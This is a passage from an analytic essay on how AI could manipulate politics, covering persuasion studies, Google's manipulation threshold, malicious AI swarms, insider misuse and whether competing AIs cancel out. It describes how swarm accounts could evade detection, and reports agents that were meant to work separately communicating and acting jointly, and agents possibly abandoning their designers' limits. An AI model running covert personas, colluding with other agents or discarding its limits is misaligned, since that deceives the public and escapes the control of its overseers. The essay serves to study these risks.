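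Those rates would be astonishing if people achieved them, but one reason not to put them into the calculation is that the models' rankings changed between the tests. ByteDance's Doubao had the lowest success rate at reversing attitudes and the highest at manipulating the vote, so the tests don't measure one general skill that would carry over to other situations.

Second, the results depend heavily on the model that plays the voter. Liu and colleagues used 9,566 records of human behaviour to train two smaller models to resist persuasion. The same persuaders then moved one model 62% less than before and the other 49% less. The researchers blame the models' original openness to persuasion on training that rewards them for pleasing users. Real voters have had no such training, and they have party loyalties, friends and memories of earlier campaigns.

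The tests may be more relevant to AI systems that work for powerful people. If a minister's AI assistant reads lobbyists' submissions and recommends which to take seriously, a lobbyist's AI could influence the minister by persuading the assistant. An assistant that gives in to persistent argument would make the minister's office vulnerable, even if the minister were very hard to persuade.

### A company threshold for manipulation

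Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model would reach this threshold if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. Google DeepMind (2026), the company's AI laboratory, presents the threshold as a way to track models that people could misuse in this way.

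Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro manipulated people more effectively than material made without generative AI, but not significantly more effectively than earlier models did. It reached neither the threshold nor the lower alert level at which Google examines a model more closely.

The nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues show how hard it is to sum up the same model's abilities in one result. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Participants changed their views less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it made them doubt their surroundings or maligned other people. These are correlations, and the model may have turned to fear and guilt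 when it was already failing to persuade.

A test of this kind measures the effect on each person reached, but not how many people are reached. If an assistant sways 1% of its users, it sways 3,000 people when 3% of the 10 million voters use it, and 30,000 when 30% do. The test result would be the same in both cases. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their studies only partly address the manipulation of groups and societies, and do not cover the use of AI to produce material for other influence campaigns. An average over thousands of paid participants also can't show whether a model could win over a particular minister.

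Google recommends only moderately strict protection against theft for a model that reaches the threshold. It reasons that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. This argument is more convincing for a campaign that has to persuade millions of people over months than for an attempt to influence one leader, whose decision could become law before anyone discovered the manipulation.

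### Many accounts acting together

Someone who doesn't control an assistant or a party could try to reach people through fake accounts. This worked badly before language models. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency employed people to run fake Twitter accounts during the American election. 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to the accounts' posts, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

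In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect AI to remove some of the limits on such operations. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. Older bot networks mostly repeated the same messages on a schedule.

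A swarm of AI-run accounts might increase reach by finding and joining receptive communities. It might increase the effect on each person by testing many versions of a message and keeping those that get the best response. The effect might also last longer because the accounts can stay in a community indefinitely, and could spend months in a hobby forum before mentioning politics.

A swarm could also make an opinion look more popular than it is. Suppose ten people in a discussion support a new road and ten oppose it. If ten fake accounts join the supporters, two-thirds of the voices favour the road. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people adjust their opinions to what others seem to think, often more than to evidence. They also note that a crowd's judgement is useful only if its members judge independently, and ten accounts under one controller add no independent judgement.

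These are predictions by 22 researchers, not measurements of what swarms have done. More than a year later, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) reports no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. The paper distinguishes such swarms from centrally managed networks of invented personas. The service that used Claude to run more than 100 personas for paying clients seems closer to a managed network. The paper, which is about Africa, also suggests that the shortage of training data in African languages may affect both what a swarm can do and how well defenders can respond. A swarm that works well in English might therefore make obvious mistakes in those languages, but the tools for detecting it might also be worse.

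Avoiding detection would also be harder than writing convincing posts. Investigators look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be a coincidence, so the accounts in a swarm have to behave differently from each other. Olejnik's personas kept the same character across very different subjects, and he suggests that this consistency could also reveal automation. The controller would have to make each account unpredictable enough to seem human while keeping all of them working towards the same goal.

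Platforms could do more to catch such accounts, but Schroeder and colleagues point out that fake activity can raise the engagement figures that platforms make money from. However, a platform would lose business if many people left because they suspected they were talking to machines. The researchers expect platforms to keep fake activity at a tolerable level rather than eliminate it.

Swarms could also make elites more valuable to a manipulator. If people stop trusting unknown accounts, they may pay more attention to celebrities, politicians and established media. Swarms could also harass journalists or politicians until they withdraw from public life, which would change whom the public hears from without persuading anybody.

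### Who would have to cooperate

If a company alters an assistant by adding one instruction to the system prompt, every copy follows it without needing to coordinate with the others.

Agents with different tasks or identities would have to work together more actively. In August 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported that AI agents meant to work separately had communicated with each other and acted jointly. That does not show that agents could run a political campaign for months, which would require them to keep to one goal while adapting to events. Schroeder and colleagues warn that large groups of agents may develop their own norms and abandon the limits their designers set. This would endanger the public and also cause problems for the swarm's operator, because the agents might stop promoting the intended message.

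Most plans would also involve people, who may have to verify an account, pay for services or meet a politician. A manipulator could hire much of this help, since private firms already sell services ranging from inflated follower counts to whole influence operations, and the staff might not know who the client was. But anyone who did know could expose the plan. If each person independently had a 5% chance of doing so, the chance of exposure would be about 10% with two people and 40% with ten. AI can reduce the number of accomplices by doing the work of writers and account managers, which may help secrecy more than persuasion.

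A manipulator inside an AI company needs access to the model or its instructions. A few people might be able to change a system prompt, whereas new post-training would probably involve more staff and leave more records. Google judges that background checks and access restrictions deal adequately with the risk that insiders will misuse models at its manipulation threshold. It would require safeguards against misuse when it released such a model to outsiders, but not when its own staff used it. Background checks and access restrictions should make it harder for an employee to act alone, but they offer less protection if the company's leaders want the change, because the leaders decide who has access.

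Whoever changes the assistant has to decide how broad the change should be. Velez and colleagues note that a company could push its users generally to the left or right instead of arguing about one policy. This would give it many more opportunities to persuade, but it would also change the assistant's answers on many subjects, giving auditors more chances to notice.

The elite route involves the people around the leader. If a cabinet of nine ministers decides by majority vote, and an AI has a 30% chance of persuading each minister independently, its chance of winning at least five votes is only about 10%. If all nine rely on the same slanted assistant, that chance could approach 30%. A leader who can decide alone is therefore an easier target than a committee, unless the committee's members all get their information from the same source.

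### The two routes compared

| | Individual route | Elite route |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Large through an assistant people already use, small for a campaign that has to start conversations | The leader's followers, and everyone the resulting policy affects |
| Skill | Today's models are persuasive enough once a conversation starts | Unknown, because nobody has tested AI persuasion on serving leaders |
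| Secrecy | An assistant's owner has to hide the instruction, and a swarm has to hide the link between its accounts | The manipulator has to hide the influence from a small number of staff and colleagues, and perhaps from the leader |
| Detection | Millions of users can notice, and auditors can test the assistant | Few people see the manipulation, but many will ask why the leader changed position |
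| Reversibility | Most of the change fades within months unless the persuasion continues | Support can last while the party defends the policy, and a law stays until somebody repeals it |
| Vulnerability to rivals | Rivals can reach the same voters, and users can switch assistants | Rival parties can attack the reversal, and colleagues can replace the leader |

A campaign chatbot can change minds without hiding that it is an AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

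### Would competing AIs cancel out?

If every party, company and pressure group has persuasive AI, their efforts might cancel out. For example, if two opposing campaigns each hold 100,000 conversations and persuade 10% of the people they talk to, both gain 10,000 supporters and the balance of opinion doesn't change. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found that partisans weigh a leader's position and an opposing argument separately, which gives this some support because it suggests that people can still respond to the second message they hear.

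The two sides' efforts cancel out only if they are about equally strong, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues give two reasons why they may not be. The first is that large companies, well-funded campaigns and governments can pay for the best systems and for more conversations. If one side in the example holds 400,000 conversations and the other 100,000, the richer side gains 30,000 people overall. But the researchers also say AI could narrow the gap, because a small charity that could never afford professional canvassers might be able to afford a chatbot.

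The second reason applies even if every campaign can buy the same system, because the supplier decides which positions its model will argue for. If the model argues at full strength for one side and hedges for the other, it might persuade ten people in a hundred for the first and six for the second. With 100,000 conversations each, the favoured side would gain 4,000 more people than the other for the same price. Suppliers already make such choices. When Costello and colleagues told several models to promote conspiracy theories, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them while others complied. Most people would welcome that choice, but a supplier could use the same control to favour a party.

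Open models limit this power, because a campaign that dislikes one supplier's rules can run an open model instead. The British experiments showed that extra training can make even a small open model much more persuasive. A supplier would therefore have the most influence where its model was clearly better than open ones, or where voters already used its assistant.

Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-meaning swarms could balance malicious ones, because platforms tend to spread posts that provoke outrage and fear, and honest groups would not impersonate people or lie to them. They consider clearly labelled defensive agents that would respond to a campaign after someone detects it, but warn that a government could use such agents to suppress dissent and that too many would drown out real people.

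Some harms from opposing campaigns would add up rather than cancel out. If both sides fill a forum with fake accounts, neither may gain supporters, but the forum's members will have good reason to distrust each other. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some manipulators may welcome being exposed, because it spreads doubt about everyone else.

Competition also gives less protection when the targets are a few leaders. Among millions of voters, small gains and losses can average out. But suppose two rivals are pulling the leader of the 25% party in opposite directions, each with an 8% chance of success. Their efforts balance on average, yet the leader would still move one way or the other about one time in six, and 375,000 voters might follow.
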